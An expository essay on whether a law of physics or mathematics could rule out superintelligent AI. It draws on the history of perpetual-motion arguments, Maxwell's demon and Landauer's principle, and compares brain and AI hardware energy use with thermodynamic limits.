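# Whether a physical or mathematical law could rule out superintelligent AI

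## How perpetual motion was ruled out, and what ruling out AI would take

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when it might arrive, and some think it never can. Among these doubters, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has compared it to a perpetual-motion machine, which physicists dismiss without examining the design. So have the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who argue that no computer can match human intelligence. If the comparison holds, there is no point in asking how hard superintelligence is to build or how dangerous it would be.

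The comparison between superintelligent AI and perpetual motion holds only if some law of physics or mathematics rules out such AI, as the energy laws ruled out perpetual motion. It therefore helps to know exactly how those laws did so.

### Two kinds of impossible machine

A perpetual-motion machine of the first kind does work without any supply of energy. In physics, work is the energy that a force delivers when it moves something, as when a motor lifts a load. The first law of thermodynamics forbids such a machine. It is a conservation law, which means that a total, in this case energy, stays fixed whatever happens inside an isolated system (one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings). The total includes every form of energy, such as heat, motion, and the energy stored in separated electric charges and unburned fuel.

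Nobody needs to understand a mechanism to check it against this law. The engineer's method, as described by Anorlunda, in *Why We Don’t Discuss Perpetual Motion Machines (PMM)*, an article for the website Physics Forums, is to imagine a closed box around the whole device and count only what crosses the wall:

energy in = energy out + losses + change in stored energy

Suppose an inventor claims that a sealed 10-kilogram box can power a 100-watt lamp forever. No energy enters the box, the lamp draws 100 joules every second, and losses cannot be negative, so the stored energy must fall by at least 100 joules every second. A hidden one-kilowatt-hour battery would last ten hours. Even if the box could convert its entire mass into energy, E = mc² gives about 9 × 10^17 joules, enough to run the lamp for about 285 million years. We can therefore tell that the claim is false without opening the box.

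One can also refute a perpetual motion machine by finding the flaw in its mechanism. The overbalanced wheel, which goes back to the twelfth-century Indian mathematician Bhaskara II, carries weights that shift outward on the descending side, where they have more leverage. It fails because fewer weights hang on that side at any moment, so the pulls cancel. But an inventor could then propose a machine that uses magnets, and this argument would not apply to it.

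A machine of the second kind is subtler, because it conserves energy. It takes heat from its surroundings and turns all of it into work. For example, a ship might draw heat from the sea to drive its propeller, leaving a wake of colder water. The sea holds an enormous amount of heat, but such a ship would violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

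Entropy measures how many microscopic states fit what an observer knows of a system. The formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of those states and Boltzmann's constant, k, gives entropy its physical units. If a box holds 100 gas molecules and each can be in the left or right half, there are 2^100 arrangements, about 10^30, and only one has all the molecules on the left. A gas that starts on the left spreads out because the molecules are spread out in nearly all the arrangements available to it. The second law of thermodynamics is therefore statistical, but a cubic centimeter of ordinary air holds more than 10^19 molecules, so nobody will ever see them all gather in one half of a container by chance.

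For the ship the sum is short. When the sea, at absolute temperature T, gives up heat Q, its entropy falls by Q/T. The engine works in cycles and ends each one as it began, so its own entropy does not change, and work carries none away. The total change is −Q/T, which is negative, so the ship cannot run. An ordinary engine gets around this by dumping part of its heat somewhere colder. If it takes heat Q at temperature T_hot and discards some at T_cold, then the entropy it dumps must at least make up for the entropy it took, which leaves for work at most

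W ≤ Q (1 − T_cold / T_hot)

An engine running between steam at 500 kelvin and a river at 300 can turn at most 40 percent of the heat it takes in into work. The ship has only one temperature to work with, so it can turn none of its heat into work.

### How the laws earned their authority

People believed that perpetual motion was impossible long before they had these laws. In 1586, the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin used its impossibility as a premise to work out how weights balance on slopes. On 3 May 1775, the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop examining papers on squaring the circle, which means constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass. According to Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie*, the ban also covered perpetual motion and the trisection of angles.

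A paper by a valet of the Duke of Orléans prompted the decision. He had arrived at π = 256/81 by assuming that the square root of any quantity is one eighth of that quantity. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on the circle since 1686, and one of its stated reasons was that over seventy years of experience had shown that refuting them was useless. That experience was a good reason to stop reading the papers, but it did not prove that the problem was impossible. The Academy had acknowledged as much in its memoirs for 1701, which Jacob quotes, conceding that geometers would long since have declared the problem impossible if they had been willing to do without absolute proof. The German mathematician Ferdinand Lindemann supplied the proof in 1882.

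Perpetual motion machines at least faced an argument from mechanics. *Perpetual Movement*, an early entry in the Encyclopaedia Britannica, argues that when bodies act on one another, any gain of motion in one direction comes with an equal gain in the opposite direction, so the total in a given direction never grows. This is close to what physicists now call conservation of momentum. But in 1670 the English bishop John Wilkins had listed chemistry, magnetism and gravity as possible sources of perpetual motion, and only gravity was well understood in eighteenth-century mechanics. An inventor with a chemical or magnetic scheme could say that the argument did not apply to it.

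The next arguments covered more kinds of machine, but they were somewhat circular because they started by assuming that perpetual motion was impossible. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine could get out of heat. He considered an ideal engine that can run backward, using up work to carry heat from cold to hot. If some other engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, returning all the heat to where it came from, and still have some work left over. The pair could repeat this forever. Carnot took that to be absurd and concluded that no engine can get more work from the same heat than the reversible one. In 1847 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in much the same way for the conservation of energy across mechanics, heat and electricity, starting from the premise that no arrangement of bodies can yield unlimited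 work. He also offered a second argument, based on assumptions about forces.

Other kinds of evidence answer the complaint. The English physicist James Joule let falling weights turn paddles in a tank of water and measured how much the water warmed. By 1850 he had found that the work of lowering 772 pounds by one foot warms one pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Friction in mercury, and between pieces of cast iron, gave figures within about half a percent of this. His electrical experiments of 1843 had averaged 838 pounds, so the agreement took some years of care. These measurements did not depend on any assumption about perpetual motion. If rubbing iron had taken a markedly different amount of work than stirring water to produce the same heat, Joule's experiments would have shown that the energy totals did not balance.

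Joule's results also contradicted Carnot's assumption that heat is a fluid that engines pass along without using up. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius in Germany and William Thomson in Scotland, later Lord Kelvin, rescued Carnot's theorem, but energy conservation alone was no longer enough to prove it, so each added a premise. Clausius assumed that heat does not flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Kelvin assumed that no engine can do work by cooling matter below the temperature of the coldest thing around it. Kelvin's premise directly rules out the sea-powered ship, so here too the impossibility was assumed from the start.

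The independent support came from predictions that had nothing to do with inventors. Kelvin's brother James noticed that water expands when it freezes and can lift a load as it does. He reasoned that pressure must lower the freezing point, because otherwise an engine made of ice could do work with no difference in temperature. In 1849 he calculated the size of the drop. Kelvin then squeezed ice to 16.8 atmospheres and measured a drop of 0.232 degrees Fahrenheit, close to the calculated 0.227. Later in the century the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained why the law holds by counting arrangements of molecules.

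For energy the deepest support came from the German mathematician Emmy Noether, in a theorem that she published in 1918. It applies to any system whose equations of motion come from a single function L, which in simple cases is the energy of motion minus the energy of position. Write q for a position and q̇ for its rate of change, and define the energy as E = q̇ ∂L/∂q̇ − L. Then the equations of motion give

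dE/dt = −∂L/∂t

The right-hand side is zero unless L changes with time. So if the laws of physics are the same tomorrow as today, energy stays constant. Suppose instead that gravity were one percent weaker on Mondays. Lifting a ten-kilogram weight by a meter on Monday and lowering it on Tuesday would then yield about one joule of free work each week.

Whether gravity changes over time is a question for measurement. Astronomers can compare light that left very distant stars billions of years ago with light from nearby ones, and as far as they can tell physics has not changed. (The total energy of the expanding universe has no simple definition, but this does not affect machines on Earth.) By 1900 physicists trusted the laws enough to reject a machine before anyone had found its flaw. When Gabriel Lippmann described a tiny ratchet that seemed to extract work from the random jostling of molecules,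 they were sure it would fail. The explanation came only in 1912, when Marian Smoluchowski pointed out that the jostling also lifts the catch, so the ratchet sometimes slips backward.

### The five exclusion conditions

"Impossible" can mean several things. Anorlunda separates what the laws of physics forbid from what is merely very difficult. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility, relative to current mathematical techniques, and not a logical one. If he is right, that is a strong objection, but demanding logical impossibility would be asking too much. Even a perpetual-motion machine is not logically impossible, because the laws of physics that forbid it could have been different without contradiction. An argument against AI would only have to meet the same standard as the argument against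 perpetual motion, which the history above lets us state as five exclusion conditions.

1. The law has support independent of the dispute. Carnot's theorem could not settle anything with an inventor who rejected its premise, whereas Joule's thermometer could. A principle can earn this kind of support without a proof: the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed treating the hardness of certain computing problems as a principle of physics, on a par with the second law. But somebody who argues that machines cannot think because thinking is something that machines cannot do has not got past 1824.

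2. The law holds for every design. The flaw in the overbalanced wheel is a fact about that wheel. AI has its own case of this. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that certain simple neural networks, in which each unit sees only a limited part of a picture, cannot tell whether a drawn figure is all in one piece. The proof is correct, and networks with more layers escape it.

3. The law forbids the claimed result itself and does not merely put a price on it. Heat does not flow by itself from a freezer at −18 °C into a kitchen at 20 °C, but a freezer moves it anyway, for a minimum of about 0.15 joules of work per joule of heat. Anyone who read the second law as a ban on refrigeration would have mistaken a bill for a prohibition.

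4. The law's threshold lies below the claimed capability. An engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin cannot turn 50 percent of its heat into work. The same law has no bearing on an engine that is supposed to reach 35 percent. A limit can be perfectly real and so far above anything anyone proposes to build that it excludes nothing of interest.

5. Nothing known already does what the law would forbid. Candidates for perpetual motion did turn up. In the eighteenth century James Cox built a clock that nobody had to wind, but it drew its energy from changes in air pressure. The Earth has been going around the Sun for billions of years, but it delivers no work in doing so. A single machine that truly ran on nothing would have meant that the law was false, or that physicists had misread its scope.

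Perpetual motion fails on all five counts, so patent examiners can reject it with little discussion. The United States patent office does not usually ask inventors for a working model, but it makes an exception for perpetual motion. A proposed law against superintelligent AI can fall short in two ways. If its only support is the claim in dispute, or if something already violates it, there is reason to doubt the law. If it covers only some designs, sets only a minimum resource requirement, or sets a limit far above what superintelligence would need, it can be as certain as anything in physics and still not rule out superintelligent AI.

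### Which AI the law would have to forbid

All of this depends on what "the claimed result" is. With perpetual motion that was clear enough, since the inventor wanted a machine that did work without any energy input. People who argue about advanced AI often have quite different systems in mind from one another.

The systems that cause most concern are goal-directed. A goal-directed AI chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome and adjusts them when circumstances change. A chess program is a limited example. It chooses each move for its effect on the chance of winning, and chooses again when the opponent does something unexpected. An AI can be goal-directed without being conscious or having feelings. The distinction matters here because a law could in principle limit how well a system steers events without limiting how well it answers questions.

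Separately, there are three levels of capability to distinguish. Human-level AI can do or learn nearly all the cognitive work that people do, about as well as they do it. Superintelligence, as defined at the outset, is much better than the best humans at nearly all of that work, but is still finite and still makes mistakes. Unlimited intelligence is an imagined system with no bound, which performs best in every possible environment, knows everything, or improves itself without end.

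Unlimited intelligence is easy to rule out. One version of it would succeed in every possible environment, and a simple example proves that no system can. A system could be in either of two worlds, each with two closed doors. In one world the prize is behind the left door and the right door is fatal, and in the other it is the reverse. The system can't tell which world it is in and gets one try. It will therefore act the same way in both, or with the same odds if it chooses at random, so it can't be sure of getting the prize in each. This proof covers every design, doesn't depend on physics, and can't be refuted by any later discovery.

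It also has no bearing on whether a machine could outdo every living chemist at chemistry. One counterexample refutes the claim about unlimited intelligence because that claim covers all environments. The claim about superintelligence only compares machines with people at the kinds of work people do, and people cannot pick the right door either. To refute that claim, a law would have to limit machines but not people.

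Suppose that ability at some kind of work is a single number, a simplification that doesn't affect the point. Let h be the level of the best humans, s the higher level that would count as superintelligence, and L the highest level that the law allows. Any finite L excludes unlimited intelligence, but excluding superintelligence requires L < s. The law also needs L ≥ h, because humans exist and obey the laws of nature. The ceiling would therefore have to fall in a narrow range, no lower than the best humans but below superintelligence. Ruling out human-level AI is harder still. A ceiling on ability alone can't do it, since people already work at that level, so the law would have to depend on some difference between people and machines.

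In 2021 the computer scientists Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the impossibility theorems that apply to AI and sorted them into five categories by the mechanism that produces the impossibility. The categories are a useful guide to where a candidate for a law against superintelligent AI might come from. Deduction covers results in which assuming that a perfect method exists leads to a contradiction. Indistinguishability covers cases like the two doors, in which situations that call for different actions look the same. Induction covers limits on generalizing from cases a learner has seen to cases it has not. Tradeoff covers results in which several desirable properties cannot all hold together. For instance, a risk score cannot in general satisfy two common standards of fairness at once when the groups it scores differ in their underlying rates. Intractability covers problems that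 a computer could solve given enough time, but that may take too long to solve in practice.

These categories cover only theorems, so physical candidates, such as limits on the heat and speed of computers, have to be considered separately. Theorems have an advantage over physical laws because they are proved, and no experiment can overturn a proof. But a proof starts from premises, and disputes over theorems about AI tend to be about those premises. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the results were too specific to apply widely, or rested on implicit assumptions that restricted their use. They also concluded that the deductive impossibilities rule out 100-percent guarantees of security. This limits what people can prove about the safety of an AI system, whether or not it is superintelligent.

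## Maxwell's demon, an imagined agent defeated by the second law

The second law of thermodynamics is a natural first candidate for a law that could rule out superintelligence, because physicists have already used it against an imaginary agent with superhuman abilities. James Clerk Maxwell described this agent in an 1867 letter, which *Maxwell's Demon* (Kastner, 2025) quotes at length. Two vessels of gas, A and B, share a wall with a small hole in it. A tiny being at the hole sees the path and speed of every molecule, and can open or close the hole with a weightless slide. It lets slow molecules pass from A into B and fast ones from B into A. Afterwards, each vessel holds as many molecules as before, but A is hotter and B is colder, and the being has done no work.

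An engine could run on that difference in temperature, and once the two vessels had reached the same temperature, the being could start again. A ship could then draw its power from the warmth of the sea. Maxwell wanted to show that the second law is only statistical. He wrote that people cannot sort molecules like this, "not being clever enough". That suggests the law binds only creatures with limited senses and dexterity, and a sufficiently intelligent one could break it. Lord Kelvin later named the being Maxwell's demon.

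A mindless version of the demon fails for the same reason as Lippmann's ratchet. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) explains that a tiny trapdoor shakes with heat like everything around it, so it lets molecules through in both directions. But this argument doesn't settle whether something that observes the molecules and decides which to let through, such as a trapdoor with a computer attached, could do better.

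### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule moving around in a box of volume V. The box is in contact with a heat bath, a body so large that exchanging heat with the box doesn't change its temperature T. The demon then goes through a four-step cycle.

1. It slides a thin partition into the middle of the box. The molecule is now in one half, but the demon does not know which.
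2. It looks, and records "left" or "right" in a memory. This is one bit of information.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, by bouncing against the partition, pushes it toward the empty half and lifts the weight. The molecule gives up energy as it pushes, and the bath replaces that energy with heat. When the partition reaches the end of the box, the molecule has the whole volume to itself again.
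4. It resets the memory to its blank state, ready for the next cycle.

The record matters because without it the demon would attach the weight the wrong way around half the time. The pressure of one molecule in a volume v is kT/v, so the work from the third step is

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from v = V/2 to v = V, = kT ln 2

At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 100-watt lamp would need some 3.5 × 10^22 cycles every second. But even this small gain would violate the second law if the other steps dissipated no energy, because the engine would turn heat from a single source entirely into work, and total entropy would fall by k ln 2 in every cycle. So either the second law is false or the demon must dissipate at least kT ln 2 somewhere in the cycle.

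### From measurement to erasure

Szilard assumed that the second law holds and concluded that measuring the molecule must produce at least enough entropy to make up for the work. He did not explain how. His paper is also unclear about which step produces the entropy. Bennett (2003) points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that the detailed calculation near the end of Szilard's paper places the increase in the resetting step.

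In 1951, the French physicist Léon Brillouin proposed an explanation for why the demon fails. The demon needs light to see a molecule, but a gas at temperature T already glows with thermal radiation. The demon's lamp must emit photons with energy well above kT to be distinguishable from that glow. The gas absorbs that energy, and its entropy rises by more than the sorting can lower it. This argument only covers detection by light, and the demon might have found another way to detect the molecule.

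In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, concluded that the computer operations that have to produce heat are the ones that discard information. Resetting a memory to 0 discards information because the result is 0 whatever the memory held before. Copying a bit onto a blank memory does not, since a second operation can undo it exactly. In 1982 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, applied this to the demon. He argued that the demon can make its observations without expending work, at least in principle, but must eventually clear its memory, which takes as much work as the engine produced. Earlier answers had overlooked the memory. *The physics of forgetting* explains that the memory is part of the system, so the cycle is not complete until the memory returns to its initial state.

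Landauer's principle follows from counting. The laws that govern individual particles are reversible, which means that two different microscopic states never turn into the same one. Suppose that a memory holds 0 or 1 with equal chances, and that for either value everything else can be in any of N microscopic states. That makes 2N possibilities. The reset merges the two values into one, but 2N different states still have to turn into 2N different states. Since the memory's value no longer tells any of them apart, the surroundings must now have 2N possible states where they used to have N. Their entropy has risen by

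ΔS = k ln(2N) − k ln N = k ln 2

If the surroundings absorb this entropy as heat at temperature T, the heat is TΔS = kT ln 2. An inefficient reset releases more. Bennett adds that the entropy can instead go into other kinds of disorder.

The entropy changes in an ideal Szilard engine then sum to zero at every step. The table gives the changes since the start of the cycle, in units of k ln 2.

| After this step | Molecule and memory together | Heat bath | Total |
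| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert the partition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measure and record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extract the work | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reset the memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the third step the molecule could be anywhere in the box again, and the memory still holds a random "left" or "right" that no longer describes anything. The entropy that the bath lost is now in that bit. Resetting the memory returns that entropy to the bath and takes kT ln 2 of work, which is all the work the engine gained.

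### Testing the cost of erasing a bit

Nobody tested Landauer's principle for about fifty years. Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The researchers used a silica bead two micrometers across, floating in water, as a one-bit memory. A laser beam jumped between two spots about a micrometer apart 10,000 times a second, creating two traps for the bead. The left trap stood for 0 and the right for 1. At high laser power, the barrier between the traps was more than 8 kT, so the bead would have crossed it by chance only about once in 3,000 seconds.

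To erase the bit, the team reduced the laser power until the barrier was about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water-filled cell so that the water dragged the bead toward the left trap with a steadily growing force, stopped the flow, and raised the barrier again. The same procedure pushed the bead to the left wherever it had started. The team repeated it a few hundred times for each setting and used the bead's path to calculate the heat.

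Slower erasures released less heat. The average followed the formula A + B/τ, where τ is the time spent pushing, and the best fit gave A = 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure. This agrees with Landauer's figure of kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT, within the measurement error of about ±0.15 kT. If A is set to Landauer's value, the fit gives about 1.5 kT for a ten-second push and just under 1 kT for a thirty-second one. Researchers are still studying how the energy needed depends on speed, for instance in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026).

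Some single runs released less heat than Landauer's limit, and a few even absorbed heat, because random kicks from the water moved the bead the right way. The principle concerns the average, so these runs do not contradict it. A more serious limitation is that the bead sometimes ended up on the wrong side, and an erasure that works only some of the time has a lower limit. In the slowest runs the push succeeded about 80 percent of the time, which lowers the limit to 0.19 kT, and the average heat released was 0.26 kT. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) therefore describes the first experiment as a test of partial erasure. Jun and colleagues built a more precise experiment, in which a feedback system created the two traps. Bérut and colleagues cite its results as confirmation of their own.

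*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which electric charge moved across a resistor in a way that erased no information, and dissipated much less than kT ln 2. So not every operation on a bit has to dissipate at least kT ln 2, contrary to what several physicists had supposed before Landauer.

### Does the defense assume what it sets out to prove?

The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton argued in the late 1990s that the information-based defense of the second law against Maxwell's demon is circular. *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory* sums up their complaint that Landauer derived his principle by assuming the second law, and Bennett then used the principle to show that the demon cannot break that law. Earman and Norton called this the "sound vs. profound" dilemma. If the demon is an ordinary physical system that obeys the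 second law, it fails for that reason, and the defense needs no principle about information. If the demon might not obey the law, a principle derived from the law cannot stop it, a weakness Carnot's theorem shared.

Bennett concedes that the objection has some merit. He still thinks Landauer's principle is useful as an explanation, because people who hear about the demon want to know exactly why it fails, and because the principle corrects the mistaken belief that every measurement has a minimum energy cost. *Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) goes further, arguing that erasing a bit is a physical process much like any other, so anyone can use ordinary mechanics to look for a way of doing it that breaks the second law. If such a simple process could break the law, violations ought to be common, but the paper's author knows of no serious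 proposal for one.

The counting argument also helps, because it starts from the reversibility of mechanics and not from the second law. It still assumes that entropy is a count of possible states, and that the surroundings are in thermal equilibrium so that this count can be converted into an amount of heat.

Earman and Norton also described a demon that never seems to erase anything. Its memory starts at "left". If it finds the molecule on the left, it runs one program, extracts the work and returns to the start. If it finds the molecule on the right, it runs a second program, which ends by changing the memory from "right" to "left". Each program is reversible, because whoever runs it knows what the memory contains. Bennett replied that the two programs together are not reversible, because both lead back to the same first instruction. Once the demon returns to that instruction, it has no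 record of which program it ran, so two states have merged into one and the demon must dissipate heat at that step.

Earman and Norton also doubted that measurement could be done without producing entropy. Bennett had proposed detecting the molecule with a delicately balanced keel, which tips under the molecule's pressure. Earman and Norton answered that a keel light enough for one molecule to tip would rock too wildly from the impacts to work as a detector. They may well be right, but then the demon would produce entropy when it measures as well as when it erases its memory.

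*Coarse-grained entropy balance of the Szilard engine* (2025) separates the claim that erasing a memory produces entropy from the claim that this is what defeats the demon. The bead experiment supports the first claim, but the second is still disputed. Kastner thinks that the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics defeats the demon, because locating the molecule takes energy. Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker hold that erasure need not produce heat and that the laws of mechanics allow a demon. Their position would matter most here, because it would mean that the second law does not cover every design. Nobody has yet built a machine that gains work in this way.

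### What the demon can still do

The second law prevents the demon only from extracting net work, on average, from a single heat bath over a full cycle that ends with its memory back in the starting state. The demon can still see, decide and sort. If it has blank memory, it can even extract net work until the memory is full. A blank one-terabyte drive, used with perfect efficiency at room temperature, would yield about 2 × 10^-8 joules, enough to lift a milligram by a couple of millimeters. With a power supply, the demon can go on sorting for as long as it has energy to reset its memory, much as a refrigerator uses energy to move heat.

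Physicists have built demons of this kind. One experiment that de Oliveira Junior and colleagues describe used two tiny metal islands in place of the two halves of the box, and one extra electron in place of the molecule. The experimenters detected which island held the electron, trapped it there, then slowly released it, extracting about kT ln 2 of work per bit with a fidelity of 75 percent. In another, a superconducting circuit replaced the gas and a microwave cavity served as the demon's memory. The circuit's entropy fell while the cavity kept the record, and resetting the cavity completed the cycle.

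A more intelligent demon would do no better overall, because any recorded bit yields at most kT ln 2 of work and takes at least that much to erase. Maxwell was therefore wrong to suggest that people cannot defeat the second law because they are not clever enough.

This is also why the demon's defeat does not carry over to superintelligence. Designing a drug or planning a military campaign better than any human does not require extracting work from a single heat bath. A data center takes in electricity and gives off heat to cooler surroundings, as an ordinary engine does. The second law sets a minimum amount of heat that it must release for each bit it erases, and today's computers already release far more than that. In terms of the exclusion conditions, the law rules out the demon's task but only sets a minimum energy requirement for thinking.

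### Lawrence's inaccessible game

Neil Lawrence hopes to get a stronger result from the same physics. In the November 2025 blog post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he asked readers to imagine the car makers of 1925 all investing in a car that needs no fuel. He wondered whether the billions that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is investing in superintelligence are the modern equivalent. Maxwell's demon partly inspired him. For the second law to hold despite the demon, the demon's decisions must be related to thermodynamic entropy, and Lawrence is looking for a comparable statement about superintelligence.

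In a footnote to the post, Lawrence narrows the claim, saying that strictly speaking a "superintelligence singularity" is what resembles perpetual motion. He does not define the phrase, but it usually means a runaway process in which AI systems keep designing better successors. If he means endless improvement, he is arguing against unlimited intelligence, not superintelligence. Yet he ends the post by calling the promise of superintelligence, without that qualification, as silly as that of perpetual motion.

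The mathematics is in a paper from the same month. Lawrence (2025), in *The Inaccessible Game*, describes an abstract system of random variables that obeys four axioms. He takes the first three from the mathematicians John Baez, Tobias Fritz and Tom Leinster, and they concern the information that a process loses. Losses from successive stages add up. If a coin toss decides between two processes, the loss is the average of their losses, weighted by the odds. And a small change to a process changes its loss only slightly. Together these imply that the loss is proportional to the drop in entropy. The fourth axiom is Lawrence's own, and says that the system is isolated from outside observation. With some further requirements, it leads him to a conservation law:

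h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ = C

Each h is a marginal entropy, the uncertainty about one variable by itself. The joint entropy H, the uncertainty about all the variables together, can still change. If two coins are glued together so that they land the same way up, each has one bit of entropy, and the marginal entropies add to two bits. Seeing one coin reveals the other, so the joint entropy is only one bit. The one-bit difference measures how strongly the coins are correlated. If the glue fails, the correlation disappears and the joint entropy rises to two bits, while the marginal entropies still add to two. Lawrence postulates that his system always moves in this direction, increasing H as fast as the conservation law allows.

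From this, Lawrence derives equations of motion with two parts, one that produces entropy and one that only moves it around. Physicists use a similar split, called GENERIC, to describe systems out of equilibrium. He also shows that under certain conditions, when the number of variables is very large, the fixed sum of marginal entropies behaves like conserved energy, and then recovers Landauer's bound. This is a sign that the framework fits known physics, but it does not answer Earman and Norton, because the derivation uses the second law. Lawrence also lists gaps, such as his unproved assumption that the probabilities belong to a convenient mathematical family.

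*The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2026) deals with how the game begins. Following the equations backward leads to a state in which H is zero and everything is correlation. The two coins cannot be in this state, because the uncertainty about a pair of coins cannot be smaller than the uncertainty about one of them. Quantum mechanics allows it, because two entangled particles can be in a completely definite joint state even though each one alone is as uncertain as possible. Lawrence therefore replaces ordinary entropy with its quantum counterpart, von Neumann entropy. He also derives a clock for the game, "entropy time", in which H rises at a constant rate.

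No bound on intelligence follows from this work yet. The 2025 paper does not represent how well a system performs a task, and none of the four contributions that the 2026 paper lists is a limit on intelligence. Lawrence wrote in the blog post that the work was a long way from its destination. To reach it, he would have to define ability within the game, prove a ceiling on it low enough to exclude superintelligence, and connect the game to real machines. An AI system constantly exchanges data, electricity and heat with the world, so it lacks the isolation that the fourth axiom requires. Drawing the boundary around the AI and everything it interacts with would solve that problem, but a conserved total for the whole would reveal little about the AI's ability.

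## The minimum energy of computation, for brains and for AI hardware

Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat that a computer must release for each bit it erases. This limit could still cap AI near the human level if thinking much better than a person took so many erasures that nobody could supply the energy or remove the heat.

### How many bits a brain could erase

Landauer's minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased at room temperature (300 kelvin) and 3.0 × 10^-21 at body temperature. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second at that minimum.

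Landauer's principle probably gives much too high an estimate of the brain's computation. The physicist David Wolpert took this view in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). A neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fiber that carries its signal, and Wolpert thought this machinery was very far from the theoretical limits of efficiency.

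Researchers more often count operations, meaning additions or multiplications of two numbers. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second were more likely than not enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, however, once wrote that the brain has many orders of magnitude more computing power than any classical computer people will ever design. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can count the brain's operations by observing its behavior. A commenter on the forum LessWrong explains that a chip's rating measures how many pairs of numbers it can add or multiply each second, returning a result for each pair, but "synaptic operations", at the junctions between neurons, don't correspond to any output measurable from outside.

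Landauer's minimum for an operation also depends on how many bits the operation erases. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit sum turns 16 bits into 8, so it erases 8. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not erase more than the 16 input bits. But an ordinary circuit multiplies in many small steps and discards information at each one, so it erases far more.

If each operation erases 16 bits, 10^15 operations per second need at least 5 × 10^-5 watts. The brain uses about 400,000 times that much. At Landauer's minimum, a machine that did as many operations as a million brains would need about 50 watts.

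### What AI hardware uses

*Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) also assumes 16 bits per operation and compares the resulting minimum with the energy that real systems use. A language model with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) uses about one joule to produce a token, which is a word or part of one. It performs roughly two operations per parameter, or 1.3 × 10^11 per token, so each operation takes about 8 × 10^-12 joules. Landauer's minimum for 16 bits is about 5 × 10^-20 joules. The hardware therefore uses around 10^8 times the minimum when it produces text, and around 10^7 times the minimum during training. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but even if both ratios were too high by a factor of 100, the hardware would still use at least around 10^5 times the minimum.

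By the same figures, a chip uses about 400 times as much energy per operation as the brain does. The energy gap may also be wide for learning. According to *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026), brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems.

### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

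In *Brain Efficiency*, a long LessWrong post, Cannell (2022) argues that the brain's efficiency could be improved by much less than a factor of 400,000. He expects people to build human-level AI, but he was arguing against the idea of a sudden leap beyond it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If so, the hardware of an AI that had just matched the brain could still improve a millionfold. If the brain is already near the limit, AI hardware would have made most of the possible improvement by the time AI matched the brain.

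Cannell's estimate differs from the simple Landauer figure for three reasons.

- **Reliability.** A bit that a computer stores with only 0.02 electronvolts of energy, close to Landauer's minimum, flips at random almost half the time. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is still about 1 percent. Dependable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times the minimum.
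- **Wiring.** Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometer long, each of which must receive the bit from its neighbor and dissipate energy in doing so. That gives about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimeter, or about 10 with weaker signals and error correction. Wires on real chips use similar amounts. For all the brain's wiring he gets between 0.1 and 1 watt.
- **Synapses.** A synapse doesn't multiply with digital circuits. It lets through a quantity of charged particles, and the result is only as precise as that quantity is steady. Cannell calculates that the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication takes about 100,000 particles, which comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

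Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for something of its size. The table shows how much this conclusion depends on what counts as the minimum energy. It uses 10^15 operations per second for the brain and about 6,000 electronvolts for Cannell's analog multiplication, a figure from one of his critics.

| | Joules per operation | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
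| --- | --- | --- |
| Landauer's minimum, 16 bits erased | 5 × 10^-20 | 1 |
| Cannell's minimum for an analog multiplication | 10^-15 | 20,000 |
| Human brain at 20 watts | 2 × 10^-14 | 400,000 |
| AI hardware producing text | 8 × 10^-12 | 200 million |

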